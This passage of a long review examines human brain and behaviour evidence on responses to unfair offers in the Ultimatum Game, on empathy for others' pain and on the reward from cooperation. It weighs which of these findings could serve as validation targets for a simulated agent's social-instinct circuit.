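The weights α and β are called "envy" and "guilt." The responder also learns what offers to expect. In the simplest version, this expectation moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each new offer.

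The formula resembles Fehr and Schmidt's, and the two are equivalent for someone who always expects $5 out of $10. An offer of $2 is $3 below that expectation and leaves the responder with $6 less than the proposer. The shortfall is always half the gap, so doubling α makes the two formulas match. An experiment can distinguish the two theories only if it changes what people expect.

Suppose Ella and Farid are each offered $3 out of $10. Ella has recently seen stingy offers and expects $2, while Farid expects $5. Let α be 2 and β be 0. Ella's error is +1, so accepting is worth $3 to her and she accepts. Farid's error is −2, so accepting is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1 to him and he rejects. In the inequity-aversion model, both would get $4 less than the proposer, so they make the same choice if they dislike inequality equally.

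If Farid's expectation moves halfway toward the offer, he will expect $4 next time. A second offer of $3 then gives an error of −1 and a value of 3 − 2 = 1, so he accepts the same offer he just refused.

A region could also respond to the size of a surprise but not its direction, which would make it a detector of general salience. Here is what each possibility predicts for an offer out of $10:

| | Expects $2, gets $3 | Expects $5, gets $3 | Expects $2, gets $5 |
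|---|---|---|---|
| **Inequality (gap)** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Norm prediction error** | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| **Salience (size of surprise)** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

*Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* tested whether people's expectations affect which offers they accept. Its 62 participants played 180 rounds against proposers from four groups, after seeing a chart of what each group had supposedly offered in the past. They accepted more offers from groups with a low average. They also accepted more low offers from groups whose past offers had varied widely, at least when the average was high. Half of the participants clearly adjusted their choices to the offers they expected, and 11% accepted everything. For the other 39%, inequity aversion explained the choices about as well as expectations did. Expectations probably affected some of this last group too, because the test favored the more complicated expectations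 model only when it fitted much better.

However, the charts may have changed how participants judged the proposer's intentions, as well as their expectations. A €5 offer could seem kind from a member of a stingy group but like a personal slight from a member of a generous one.

Two earlier studies looked for these errors in the brain. Chang and Sanfey (2013) asked responders in advance what offers they expected, and found that violated expectations explained their choices better than inequity aversion alone. Activity in the anterior cingulate tracked these violations. Xiang and colleagues (2013) got one group of responders used to high offers and another used to low offers, then gave both groups the same offers. The groups rejected them at different rates, and the norm prediction errors from a learning model correlated with activity in the anterior insula and the ventral striatum.

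In *The role of the anterior insula in social norm compliance and enforcement*, Bellucci, Feng and colleagues (2018) combined studies of the ultimatum and trust games. They suggest that the upper part of the right anterior insula helps generate expectations about what others will do, while the lower part produces the aversive feeling that leads to punishment. They inferred these roles from the other brain regions each part works with and did not test them directly, so this is a hypothesis that would be worth testing trial by trial.

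The anterior insula also responds to violated expectations when nobody else is involved, which is the main difficulty for a social interpretation. *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* describes an experiment in which cues indicated how likely people were to get a pleasant or an unpleasant liquid. The insula responded more to the same outcome when it had been uncertain than when it had been certain, whether that outcome was the pleasant liquid, the unpleasant liquid or no liquid. *Disentangling predictive processing in the brain*, a meta-analysis of many tasks that violated people's predictions, found consistent activity in the insula and the adjoining frontal cortex.

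People may also compare how they feel with how they expected to feel. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* cites evidence that responders punish more when an offer makes them feel worse or more agitated than they expected. An agent built around this idea would need to predict its own emotional state as well as the offer.

### People who accept more unfair offers

If the insula response drives rejection, people who seldom reject unfair offers should show a weaker response. One imaging experiment compared 26 experienced Buddhist meditators with 40 people who didn't meditate, using offers out of $20. The meditators accepted 54% of the $1 offers and 61% of the $2 offers, while the controls accepted 28% and 42%.

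In the controls, the anterior insula was more active after unfair offers than after fair ones, and controls with a stronger response accepted fewer of the worst offers. The correlations were −0.41 on the left and −0.45 on the right, at the locations Sanfey and colleagues had reported. This replicates the 2003 result well, in twice as many people. The meditators' anterior insula activity did not differ significantly between fair and unfair offers, but unfair offers activated the back of their insula, which receives information about the state of the body.

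The data don't fully support the researchers' conclusion that meditators can separate their emotional reaction from their behavior. The correlations in the meditators were −0.23 and −0.31, and with groups of this size they could easily differ from the controls' correlations by chance. The two groups' responses to unfair offers differed only barely in the left anterior insula and not in the right. Meditation may also attract people who were already less bothered by unfairness.

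A later experiment addressed the last problem by training people. In *Mindfulness training increases cooperative decision making in economic exchanges*, 26 people took an eight-week mindfulness program and 24 took a different course. Only the mindfulness group became more willing to accept the most unfair offers.

Nine of the controls and 14 of the meditators accepted more than 85% of the worst offers. Among these people, the controls had more activity in the DLPFC and the meditators had more in the cortex that represents bodily sensation. The groups were small and the statistical threshold was lenient. If the result is right, people can tolerate unfair offers in at least two ways, and an agent that accepts them could match one group's scans but not the other's. It would also mean that training affects the insula response, so the response can't be a direct measure of an innate drive.

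### Sweating over an offer

One of the clearer results comes from skin conductance, a cruder measure than a brain scan. According to Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues, van 't Wout and colleagues (2006) found that skin conductance rose more before responders rejected an unfair offer than before they accepted one. *Does interoceptive awareness affect the ability to regulate unfair treatment by others?* cites a study in which people who were better at sensing their own bodily signals showed a larger difference and reported more anger.

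Strong arousal isn't necessary for rejecting an unfair offer, although a small amount may still play a part. Civai and colleagues (2010) tested whether arousal causes rejection, with a design that Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues later used in a brain scanner. Unfair offers to the participant produced more arousal and worse feelings than unfair offers to a stranger, especially when the participant rejected them. But participants rejected both kinds of offer about as often.

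Human arousal, measured by skin conductance, is greater when the unfairness is personal. For validating an agent, this finding is more useful than another brain region that responds to unfairness. If two agents rejected unfair offers equally often for themselves and for strangers, behavior alone would not distinguish one that enforces a fairness rule from one that also takes unfair treatment personally. Skin conductance could favor the second agent as the closer match to humans. That agent would need separate variables for arousal and rejection, because arousal can differ even when rejection rates do not.

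### Brain stimulation and brain damage

Knoch and colleagues (2006) used repeated magnetic pulses to disrupt the right DLPFC and found that responders accepted more unfair offers, though they still judged the offers unfair. *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making* notes that electrical stimulation of the same region has also lowered rejection rates. Sanfey and colleagues had thought that the DLPFC represented the goal of making money, in which case disrupting it should have made people reject more offers. Researchers now usually think that the right DLPFC helps people resist the temptation to take the money.

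The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) does respond to unfair offers, as the imaging showed. But the 2003 interpretation of its role appears to have been backwards, at least for the right side, and an agent designed around that interpretation would have had a component with the wrong effect on behavior. Disrupting the right DLPFC with stimulation also changes activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, so the change in behavior may not come from the stimulated region alone.

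Studies of patients with insula damage test the insula's role more directly. Gu and colleagues (2015), in *Necessary, Yet Dissociable Contributions of the Insular and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortices to Norm Adaptation*, tested seven such patients. They were more sensitive than healthy people to offers that fell short of their expectations, but were slow to adjust those expectations as the offers changed. If the insula generated the dislike of unfairness, they should have been less bothered by low offers. The study can't rule out an emotional role for the insula, because it had only seven patients and their brains had had time to adapt to the damage. But it suggests that the insula helps people learn what to expect, and that other parts of the brain can produce the objection to a bad offer.

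Studies of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, have had contradictory results. Koenigs and Tranel (2007) reported that patients with this damage rejected more unfair offers and suggested that they had trouble controlling their emotions. Moretti and colleagues (2009) found the same increase when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later, but not when patients could see banknotes in front of them. The patients may therefore have had trouble valuing money they couldn't see. But the six patients with this damage in the study by Gu and colleagues were more likely than healthy people to accept the most unfair offers. These groups are too small, and the tasks too different, for a modeler to use the direction of the effect as a target.

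### Dopamine and serotonin during the game

Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context and value*, cite studies in which people rejected more unfair offers when a special diet lowered their serotonin and fewer when a drug raised it. But these treatments act over hours and throughout the brain, so they don't show what serotonin does at the moment an offer appears.

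Batten and colleagues measured this in four patients with Parkinson's disease who were awake during surgery to implant electrodes for treatment. The surgeons temporarily inserted a thin carbon fiber into the substantia nigra, a midbrain structure, at a site that sends signals to much of the brain. Rapid changes in voltage at the fiber's tip set off chemical reactions, and a machine-learning model converted the resulting currents into estimates of dopamine and serotonin levels ten times a second. Each patient had two operations and played 60 rounds during each, half with what they believed were people and half with a computer. Offers ranged from $1 to $9 out of $20.

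Patients accepted 50% of offers from people and 75% of offers from the computer. Overall dopamine was higher in the rounds with people, but it did not differ between accepted and rejected offers. Overall serotonin did not differ in either comparison. In the second after an offer appeared, dopamine rose if the offer was better than the previous one and fell if it was worse, while serotonin rose and fell with the size of the current offer. Both quick responses were the same whether the offer came from a person or the computer.

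The higher overall dopamine in rounds with people may be a response to novelty rather than to social interaction itself. Every human proposer had a new face and name, while the computer had the same picture in all 30 rounds.

The quick dopamine response resembles a prediction error, but only if the patient expected each offer to match the last one. The offers came in random order and averaged about $5, so a patient who had learned this would have expected about $5 every time. The error would then be the offer minus $5, which rises and falls with the offer, as serotonin did. Without knowing what the patients expected, it is hard to tell which chemical signaled the error. Since neither quick response depended on whether the proposer was a person, they look more like general signals of value than signals of unfairness. Four patients with an average age of 71 and a disease that destroys dopamine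 neurons are also a limited basis for a model of healthy people, although the comparisons were within each patient.

### What an agent would have to reproduce

A modeler who uses anterior insula activity as a target has to decide which of an agent's signals should match it: dislike of inequality, norm prediction error or general salience. Any of the three could reproduce the standard unfair-minus-fair contrast. Any of them could also reproduce the larger response to a $1 offer than to a $2 offer, because the $1 offer is more unequal, further below most people's expectations and more surprising.

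General salience explains the insula results at least as well as the other two explanations, since the region also responds to uncertain liquids, including pleasant ones. But salience can't explain why people reject offers. Surprises can be good or bad, so an agent that tracked only how surprising an offer was would have no basis for refusing $1 out of $10 and accepting $9. It would need another variable to distinguish good from bad, and a match with insula activity might not test that variable. Researchers who linked the insula to the agent's dislike of inequality could therefore get a good match to the scans without testing what produces the dislike.

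Of the three, a norm prediction error that applies to strangers as well as to the agent has the best support as an explanation of the choices themselves. It accounts for the effect of expectations and, with a suitable starting expectation, for what inequity aversion explains in the ordinary game. But the formula depends only on the offer and the expectation, so it predicts as many rejections in the impunity game as in the ultimatum game, while Buskens and colleagues found about a fifth as many in the impunity game. The agent would also have to care about how its refusal affects the proposer. And it would have to treat people and computers differently without ignoring computers, since the patients in the surgical study still rejected a quarter of computers' offers. If Byrnes's "thinking of a conspecific" flag controlled the whole reaction and stayed off for a computer, the agent would reject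 none of those offers.

A more demanding target would include offers that are surprisingly good. If someone expects $2 out of $10 and gets $5, the inequality is zero, the norm prediction error is positive and the surprise is large. If the insula tracks inequality, it would respond less to this offer than to an expected $2. If it tracks salience, it would respond more, and would also respond more to an unexpectedly bad offer. If it tracks the signed error, its response would move in opposite directions for the two surprises. Researchers could make these comparisons within each participant, but they would need to record what each person expected before every offer, which most imaging studies of the game have not done.

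## Responses to another person's pain

Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit is meant to explain responses to another person's pain. Its predictor learns from a person's own displeasure and later responds to other people's, so some of the same neurons should be active in both cases. Brain recordings could in principle test this. Neuroscientists have argued for two decades about whether feeling pain and seeing it have anything in common in the brain and, if so, what.

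### Pain, distress and concern

Suppose Ben shuts his finger in a car door while Ana watches. Ben feels *first-hand pain*. Researchers call Ana's response *vicarious pain* or empathy for pain, although most people in her position would not say their own finger hurts. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) reserves "empathy" for a state in which an observer partly shares what the other person feels.

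Sharing Ben's feeling can lead Ana to *empathic concern*, which is directed at Ben and makes her want to help him. It can also lead to *personal distress*, her own discomfort, which she can relieve by looking away. According to *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, the same brain signals may lead to either response, and distress can interfere with helping.

If a friend's suffering produces a negative reward, a simulated agent might learn to help its friends, or to avoid them whenever they suffer. A brain scan of a person watching someone in pain would not show whether she is inclined to help or to leave. To find out, researchers would have to give her the chance to do either.

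### The overlap

*Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (Singer and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on responses to another person's pain. The researchers recruited 16 couples and scanned the woman in each while her partner sat beside the scanner. According to HealthDay, a health news service, both partners had electrodes on their right hands that delivered short painful or painless stimulation. On some trials the woman received the painful stimulus, and on others a signal indicated that her partner was receiving it.

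The anterior insula on both sides, part of the anterior cingulate, the brainstem and the cerebellum were active both when a woman was in pain and when her partner was. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires had stronger insula and cingulate responses to their partner's pain. The back of the insula and the cortex that represents touch and movement responded only to the women's own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that people share the unpleasantness of someone else's pain but not the bodily sensation.

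Later studies repeatedly found the same overlap, and it became the main evidence for the *shared representations* theory, which holds that people understand others' feelings by using the brain processes that produce their own. But neither region responds only to pain, and a signal that your partner is about to get a shock is alarming and important as well as sad, so the overlap could reflect those reactions instead. Two separate groups of neurons could also produce the same activity in a voxel.

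### Separate patterns

Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, looked for brain patterns that track how much pain a person feels or sees. They scanned 28 people in two sessions. In one, participants felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the left forearm or foot. In the other, they looked at pictures of injuries to other people's hands and feet and imagined the injuries were happening to them. Each stimulus lasted 11 seconds, and participants then rated how intense the pain was or would be. The average ratings were almost the same in the two sessions, so the sessions did not differ simply in how intense the pain seemed.

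For felt pain, the researchers used the existing Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS). For observed pain, they trained a new Vicarious Pain Signature on the ratings of the pictures. Here is how often each signature picked out the more intense condition in a forced-choice test:

| | Neurologic Pain Signature | Vicarious Pain Signature |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest vs. lowest heat** | 100% | 64% |
| **Worst vs. mildest injuries** | 32% | 100% |

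Neither signature did significantly better than chance on the other kind of pain. The NPS depends heavily on the insula, the dACC and areas that receive signals from the body. The new signature depends on the amygdala and on regions that people use to think about other people's thoughts, such as the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes. Across the whole brain, the two sets of weights were uncorrelated (−0.03).

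Krishnan and colleagues then looked only at the parts of the anterior insula and dACC that were active in both sessions, where a shared process would be most likely. The weights of the two signatures were negatively correlated there (−0.31 and −0.41). The researchers also trained new patterns within each region, but the patterns for felt pain did not predict observed pain, or vice versa.

Similarly, the researchers could tell from a scan with 93% accuracy whether the pain was in an arm or a leg, both when people felt pain and when they observed it. The information about felt pain came partly from the somatosensory cortex, which maps the body, while the information about observed pain came from other areas, including the midline of the frontal lobe.

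This is good evidence that most of the brain's response to a picture of an injury differs from its response to a burn, but weaker evidence that the two share nothing. With 28 people, an observed accuracy of 64% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 44% to 81%. The patterns within single regions were also poor at predicting observed pain, identifying the worse injuries 71% of the time in the insula and 57% in the dACC. If a pattern can barely predict observed pain from other scans of observed pain, its failure to predict felt pain isn't very informative.

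A signature's score can also hide a shared signal. The NPS score fell below zero for the pictures because they activated visual and other areas that have negative weights. Here is a made-up example with three locations, showing how much activity rises from the milder condition to the more intense one:

| | Shared location | Bodily location | Visual location | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
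| **Weight** | +1 | +4 | −3 | |
| **Heat** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 8 + 0 = 9 |
| **Pictures** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 |

The first location responds equally to felt and observed pain, yet the score goes up for one and down for the other. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that training one pattern on both kinds of pain at once would have been a more sensitive way to find a shared response.

### Shared displeasure

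*Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* distinguishes two challenges to the shared representations theory. The milder one is that brain responses to felt and observed pain do overlap, but the overlap reflects something more general than pain, such as arousal or negative feeling. The stronger one is that felt and observed pain share no representation at all, and only seem to because researchers looked at large brain regions.

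Jamil Zaki and colleagues developed the milder view in a 2016 review, arguing that observing pain involves some processes specific to pain and others shared with many unpleasant experiences. In 2011, Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues had found that a classifier trained on right insula activity during felt pain could identify when people were viewing pictures of hands in pain, and the reverse. In 2016, they published evidence for the milder view, finding that a pattern in the left anterior insula common to felt and observed pain also appeared with disgust and unfairness.

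Krishnan and colleagues take this as support for their own conclusion, since whatever is shared isn't specific to pain. That is a problem for the view that Ana feels a copy of Ben's pain, but not for Byrnes's account. The predictor in his circuit trains on displeasure of every kind, including bad tastes and insults, and the circuit doesn't need to identify Ben's finger as the cause. A shared signal for displeasure would fit the circuit better than a shared signal for pain.

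In 2009, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues scanned patients who had been insensitive to pain since birth, and found that their anterior insula and midcingulate cortex responded largely normally to other people's pain. These patients could not have learned the response from their own pain, but they could have learned it from their many other unpleasant experiences.

Arousal would also explain these results, because pain, disgust and unfairness are both unpleasant and more arousing than the neutral events that researchers compare them with. The predictor's output should move in opposite directions when Ben is miserable and when he is delighted, whereas arousal should rise in both cases. An experiment that includes only unpleasant events therefore can't separate the two.

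### Injured limbs and pained faces

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, found more that was specific to pain. They scanned 238 people who simply looked at pictures of injured limbs, faces in pain, and harmless versions of each. In forced-choice tests, a brain pattern trained on the limb pictures identified the pained faces 69% of the time, and one trained on the face pictures identified the injured limbs 78% of the time. Both figures are well above chance but lower than the 96% and 88% that the patterns achieved on their own kind of picture.

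Zhou and colleagues then trained a general pattern on both kinds of picture. It distinguished painful pictures from harmless ones 91% of the time, but unpleasant pictures without pain from neutral ones only 59%, so it did not mainly measure negative feeling or arousal, although 59% was still slightly better than chance. The pattern also distinguished levels of painful heat in people who had taken part in the original NPS study. They located the shared information mostly in the middle of the insula.

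The two experiments' results may differ because Zhou and colleagues compared injuries with harmless scenes, while Krishnan and colleagues compared bad injuries with milder ones. A brain response that was equally strong for every injury would show up in the first comparison and cancel out in the second. But painful and harmless pictures also differ in more ways than bad and milder injuries do, such as whether they show a threat to the body, and painful heat might also evoke a response to bodily threat.

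Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, tried all three signatures on data from other experiments. Everyone had looked at painful and harmless pictures of hands and feet, but with different instructions. The table shows whether each signature was reliably higher for the painful pictures:

| People and task | NPS | Krishnan's signature | Zhou's signature |
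|---|---|---|---|
| **40 people, rating any pain they felt themselves** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **71 people, imagining themselves or a stranger** | No | Only when imagining themselves (61%) | Yes |
| **64 people, only looking** | Yes | No | No |

No signature worked in every experiment. Krishnan's signature did worst, even though it was trained on similar pictures. It may respond to the effort of imagining an injury to oneself, which is what participants in the original study did.

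The NPS result is more surprising, because the signature was not supposed to respond to other people's pain. Li and colleagues think individual differences explain it. About a quarter of people say they feel some pain when they see someone get hurt, typically about 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Many of these people were deliberately recruited for the first and third groups. The NPS was higher for the painful pictures in 79% of the people who report feeling such pain, compared with 58% of everyone else. The largest responses were in the right anterior insula and the midcingulate.

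Krishnan and colleagues didn't separate participants who feel others' pain in their own bodies from those who don't, so averaging could have hidden a shared response in a minority. A modeler who wants a human target therefore has to decide which humans to copy, because an agent that matches the average person may match neither group.

### Changing a person's own pain

If Ana's response to Ben's pain depends on the processes that produce her own pain, reducing her pain should also reduce her response to his. Experimenters can reduce her pain with placebo analgesia, the relief people get from an inactive treatment they believe is a painkiller.

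Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, gave 49 people a pill that they described as a strong painkiller, and compared them with 53 people who received no such treatment. During the scan, participants sometimes got a painful shock and sometimes saw that another person in the room was getting one. The placebo group knew that the other person had not taken anything. These are the differences between the groups, in standard deviations:

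| | Own pain | Other person's pain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating of how painful it was** | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| **Own discomfort while watching** | – | 0.44 |
| **Activity in the insula and midcingulate** | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Placebo analgesia works partly through the brain's own opioids, so a second experiment tested whether the placebo's effects depended on them. All 50 participants took the placebo, and half of them also took naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors. Naltrexone cancelled the placebo's effect on participants' ratings of their own pain and of the other person's. This experiment did not include brain scans.

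These studies provide stronger evidence than a simple overlap because the experimenters intervened instead of only observing. But a person who believes they have taken a painkiller may also expect shocks to hurt less in general, or may judge another person's pain by their own experience of the shock. The effects on brain activity are also modest. In the right insula, the placebo had no significant effect on responses to the other person's pain, and the researchers used one-tailed tests throughout.

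Two follow-ups from the same laboratory suggest that the shared part isn't a copy of the bodily sensation. Hartmann and colleagues put a placebo gel on the right hand of 45 people and showed them pictures of other people's left and right hands in pain. If people felt another person's injury in their own matching hand, the gel should have made injured right hands easier to watch. It had no such effect on ratings or brain activity, and an exploratory analysis found *more* insula activity for right hands. Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect*, found that a placebo painkiller also reduced responses to unpleasant touch, both felt and observed. Blocking opioids reversed the effects on pain but not those on touch, so more than one process may be involved.

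The newest experiment, *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm, 2026), gave 35 participants naltrexone in one session and an inactive pill in the other. The researchers told participants that the pill would improve the scanner's signal, so they had no reason to expect it to affect pain. The researchers predicted that blocking opioids would increase both first-hand and empathic pain. Instead, naltrexone lowered participants' ratings of their own pain by 0.43 standard deviations and of their discomfort at the other person's pain by 0.36. It didn't significantly change their estimates of how much the other person was suffering. A technical fault made the brain scans unusable.

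Braunstein and colleagues emphasize that both effects went in the same direction, even though it was the wrong one. They also argue that the drug can't have dulled people's feelings in general, because that would have lowered their estimates of the other person's pain too. That argument is weak, because someone whose own feelings were dulled could still estimate correctly how much a shock hurts another person. The effect on discomfort would not remain significant after correction for testing three ratings. The researchers say that no one has yet independently replicated the placebo findings, although another group has found that the painkiller acetaminophen reduces empathy for pain.

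None of this shows which stage of Byrnes's circuit would be responsible. Numbing Ana's hand should have little immediate effect on her response to Ben, because the circuit disconnects her model of bodily feelings from her body at that moment. A drug that acts on the model, the predictor or the reward that follows could affect her response, and the insula and cingulate are rich in opioid receptors. A local anesthetic would be a cleaner test than a placebo gel, because it stops pain signals in the hand whether or not the participant expects it to.

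### Liked and disliked people

The circuit's most distinctive prediction comes from the friend/enemy setting. Disliking Ben should reverse the reward Ana gets from his pain, but not the predictor's output.

A 2006 experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues came close to testing this. Sixteen men and 16 women first played an economic game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who played unfairly. Then, in a brain scanner, participants saw signals that they or one of the actors was getting a painful shock. Both men and women had insula and cingulate responses to the fair player's pain. In men, these responses were much weaker when the unfair player was in pain, and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was more active. This increase was larger in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge. Women showed neither change clearly.

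The circuit predicts the accumbens result if the men had come to see the unfair player as an enemy. The insula result is harder to explain, because the insula should have responded about equally to both players if it carried the predictor's output. Insula activity may instead reflect how bad the event is for the observer, or the men may have paid less attention to someone they disliked. In the second case, dislike would weaken the detection of suffering as well as reverse its value, and the circuit would need another connection.

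The sex difference is also too uncertain to justify building separate male and female circuits into a model. The study included only 16 people of each sex, and the researchers noted that physical punishment might appeal more to men than other kinds of revenge would.

In 2010, Grit Hein and colleagues connected these responses to helping. Sixteen male football fans watched a supporter of their own team or a rival team get painful shocks, and could then take some of his pain themselves. Insula activity while they watched a fellow supporter in pain best predicted helping him. Accumbens activity while they watched a rival in pain, along with a negative opinion of him, best predicted refusing to help.

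Taking a shock for someone is a much better sign of concern than an insula response alone. But with 16 people, even a correlation of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.84. As with any reverse inference, accumbens activity doesn't prove that the fans enjoyed a rival's pain, because a surprising event or relief at avoiding a shock might also produce it.

This combination is still a more useful validation target than the overlap between felt and observed pain. To match it, an agent would need one variable that responds to suffering and a reward that reverses depending on who is suffering, and it would have to help accordingly. An agent whose only social variable was arousal might match the insula response, but it would have no reason to help a friend but not an enemy.

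### Testing the shared predictor

Byrnes's circuit requires felt and observed pain to share activity only in the cortical model of bodily feelings and the predictor that reads it. It doesn't imply that observing pain reproduces most of the brain's response to feeling it, so the separate patterns that Krishnan and colleagues found don't refute it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes guesses that many short-term predictors are small clusters of neurons in the amygdala, the lateral septum or part of the nucleus accumbens. He suggests that the one that reads other people's arousal may be in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. A signature that combines thousands of voxels could easily miss a cluster that small.

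Timing is also a problem, because the simulation lasts a fraction of a second, while participants looked at each picture for 11 seconds and deliberately imagined the injury. Most of the signal probably came from the imagining. This is only a partial excuse, though, because Ana's attention would return to the injury several times in 11 seconds, and many brief responses could add up to a measurable one. When Krishnan and colleagues followed the signatures through each trial, they found no sign at any point that either one responded to the other kind of pain.

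The task may not have fully engaged the circuit either. The pictures showed hands and feet, without the faces or voices that would trigger Byrnes's innate detectors. Participants were also supposed to think of the injury as their own. The predictor might still have responded, since imagining one's own pain also activates the model of bodily feelings, but the experiment provides little evidence of how people react to someone else's pain.

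Suppose a study like this would miss a shared predictor 80% of the time if one exists, and would find nothing 95% of the time if none exists. Finding nothing then favors the absence of a shared predictor by a factor of only 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. These numbers are invented, but anyone who says the scans are too coarse and slow to count against the circuit must accept similar ones. They can't then treat the overlap in the insula as strong evidence for the circuit, because arousal or attention would produce that overlap even without a shared predictor.

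Electrodes inside the brain could solve the timing problem. In 2022, Efe Soyman and colleagues reported recordings from the insula of seven patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. The patients watched short videos of a face reacting to pain or a hand being hit with a belt, and rated the person's pain. Electrical activity in the insula rose with their ratings, so the evidence linking the insula to observed pain doesn't rest on blood flow measurements alone. The study didn't measure responses to the patients' own pain, so it can't show whether the same neurons respond to both.

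A better test would record from the same brain locations during a person's own pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and during brief glimpses of liked and disliked people who are happy or in pain. If Byrnes is right, some locations should distinguish pleasure from displeasure within a fraction of a second, and in the same way for the observer and everyone the observer sees. Reward-related activity should then change in opposite directions for friends and enemies. If the shared response is only arousal, those locations should respond in much the same way to a friend's delight and a friend's pain.

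## Reward from cooperation

Byrnes's circuit should make people glad about a friend's good fortune as well as upset by a friend's pain. Researchers have looked for social rewards by scanning people while they cooperate, receive fair offers or give money away. All three tend to increase activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds to money. A rise in striatal activity has several possible causes, so these results don't establish that people find cooperation rewarding in itself.

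Suppose Grace and Hugo both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and Grace's ventral striatum becomes more active. There are at least four possible reasons:

- She has just earned $2.
- She wasn't sure that Hugo would cooperate, so the result was better than she expected.
- They will play again, so she can now expect more cooperation and more money.
- She values the cooperation itself, perhaps because Hugo treated her well or because he earned something too.

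The activity could reflect money, surprise, future gain or social value. Only social value would be evidence of a social drive, because an agent that cared only about money could respond to the other three.

### Playing with a person or a computer

Rilling, Gutman and colleagues (2002), in *A Neural Basis for Social Cooperation*, scanned 36 women, 19 in one experiment and 17 in another, as they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds and used the common set of payoffs, from $0 to $3 a round.

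The ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, which is just above the eyes, responded most to mutual cooperation. The last column of this table shows how often each outcome produced the strongest response at one location in the ventral striatum, across 61 sessions with supposedly human partners:

| Outcome | She earns | Earnings minus expected earnings | Sessions with the strongest response |
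|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | $2 | +$0.14 | 30 |
| **Both defect** | $1 | −$1.47 | 19 |
| **Only she cooperates** | $0 | −$1.86 | 6 |
| **Only she defects** | $3 | +$0.53 | 6 |

The third column is a rough calculation based on how often each outcome followed a round of mutual cooperation in the first experiment. For example, when a woman cooperated again after such a round, her partner also cooperated about 93% of the time. She could therefore expect $1.86 on average, only slightly less than the $2 she got when her partner cooperated.

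Striatal activity often fell when a woman exploited her partner, even though she then earned the most money and beat her expectations by the most. Neither the amount of money nor surprise about it explains these results, since both predict the strongest response to this outcome. In interviews after the scan, participants usually described mutual cooperation as the most satisfying outcome. They said they liked exploitation less because it made them feel guilty or because it would probably provoke the partner to defect and reduce their later earnings.

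The second reason involves only future gain and could explain much of the pattern. Suppose five rounds remain, and a player expects to earn $2 per round if cooperation continues but only $1 if it breaks down. Mutual cooperation is worth $12 ($2 now and $10 later), and exploiting the partner is worth $8 ($3 now and $5 later). If a temporal-difference learning program predicted $12, its reward prediction error would be 0 after mutual cooperation and −4 after exploiting the partner. This signal would favor cooperation even though the program's only reward was money.

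Future gain does not explain why mutual defection often produced the strongest response. But mutual defection was fairly rare, so the estimates of that response were noisy and could have been highest by chance in some sessions.

Rilling and colleagues also found that the striatum responded more strongly to cooperation in women whose cooperation tended to last. The correlation was 0.70 across 17 women, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.33 to 0.88. If the response reflected only surprise, it should have been weaker in these women, because they had more reason to expect cooperation. Future gain and social value could each explain the correlation.

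Two comparisons in the study give more direct evidence about social value. In the first experiment, the women also did a control task in which they picked a square and received a random amount from $0 to $3. Earning $2 rather than another amount raised activity in the ventral striatum more in the game with a person than in the control task. The amount of money therefore can't fully explain the response, but future gain still might, because picking a square had no effect on later rounds.

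In the second experiment, participants played every game with the same computer program, but were told that their partner in two games was a woman they had already met and that their partner in the third was a computer. The orbitofrontal cortex responded to mutual cooperation with either partner, while the ventral striatum responded only when participants thought their partner was human. Since the payoffs and the program's strategy were the same, this difference is the study's best evidence that cooperation has social value.

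But a significant response to one partner and a nonsignificant response to the other is weaker evidence of a difference than a direct comparison would be. Participants also cooperated less when they believed their partner was a computer, which left fewer rounds of mutual cooperation to measure. If they cooperated less because they trusted the computer less, they may also have expected less future gain from it. The researchers also suggested that the striatum might have been responding to the success of a risky decision.

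### Games without a future

Single-round games remove most of the future gain from cooperating. Rilling, Sanfey and colleagues (2004), in *Opposing BOLD responses to reciprocated and unreciprocated altruism in putative reward pathways*, scanned 19 people playing a series of these games. Activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose when a partner returned a participant's cooperation and fell when the partner defected. The researchers interpreted this as a reward prediction error that helps people learn whom to trust.

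The result shows that the striatum can respond to cooperation without the prospect of another round, but it doesn't isolate social value. In any prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns more if the partner cooperates too, so money and surprise could have produced both the rise and the fall.

In *The Neural Responses to Social Cooperation in Gain and Loss Context*, 25 women played single rounds of a game that determined either how much money they won or how much they lost. In both versions, they reported more positive emotions after mutual cooperation, and the orbitofrontal cortex responded to it. The ventral striatum responded to mutual cooperation only when there was money to win.

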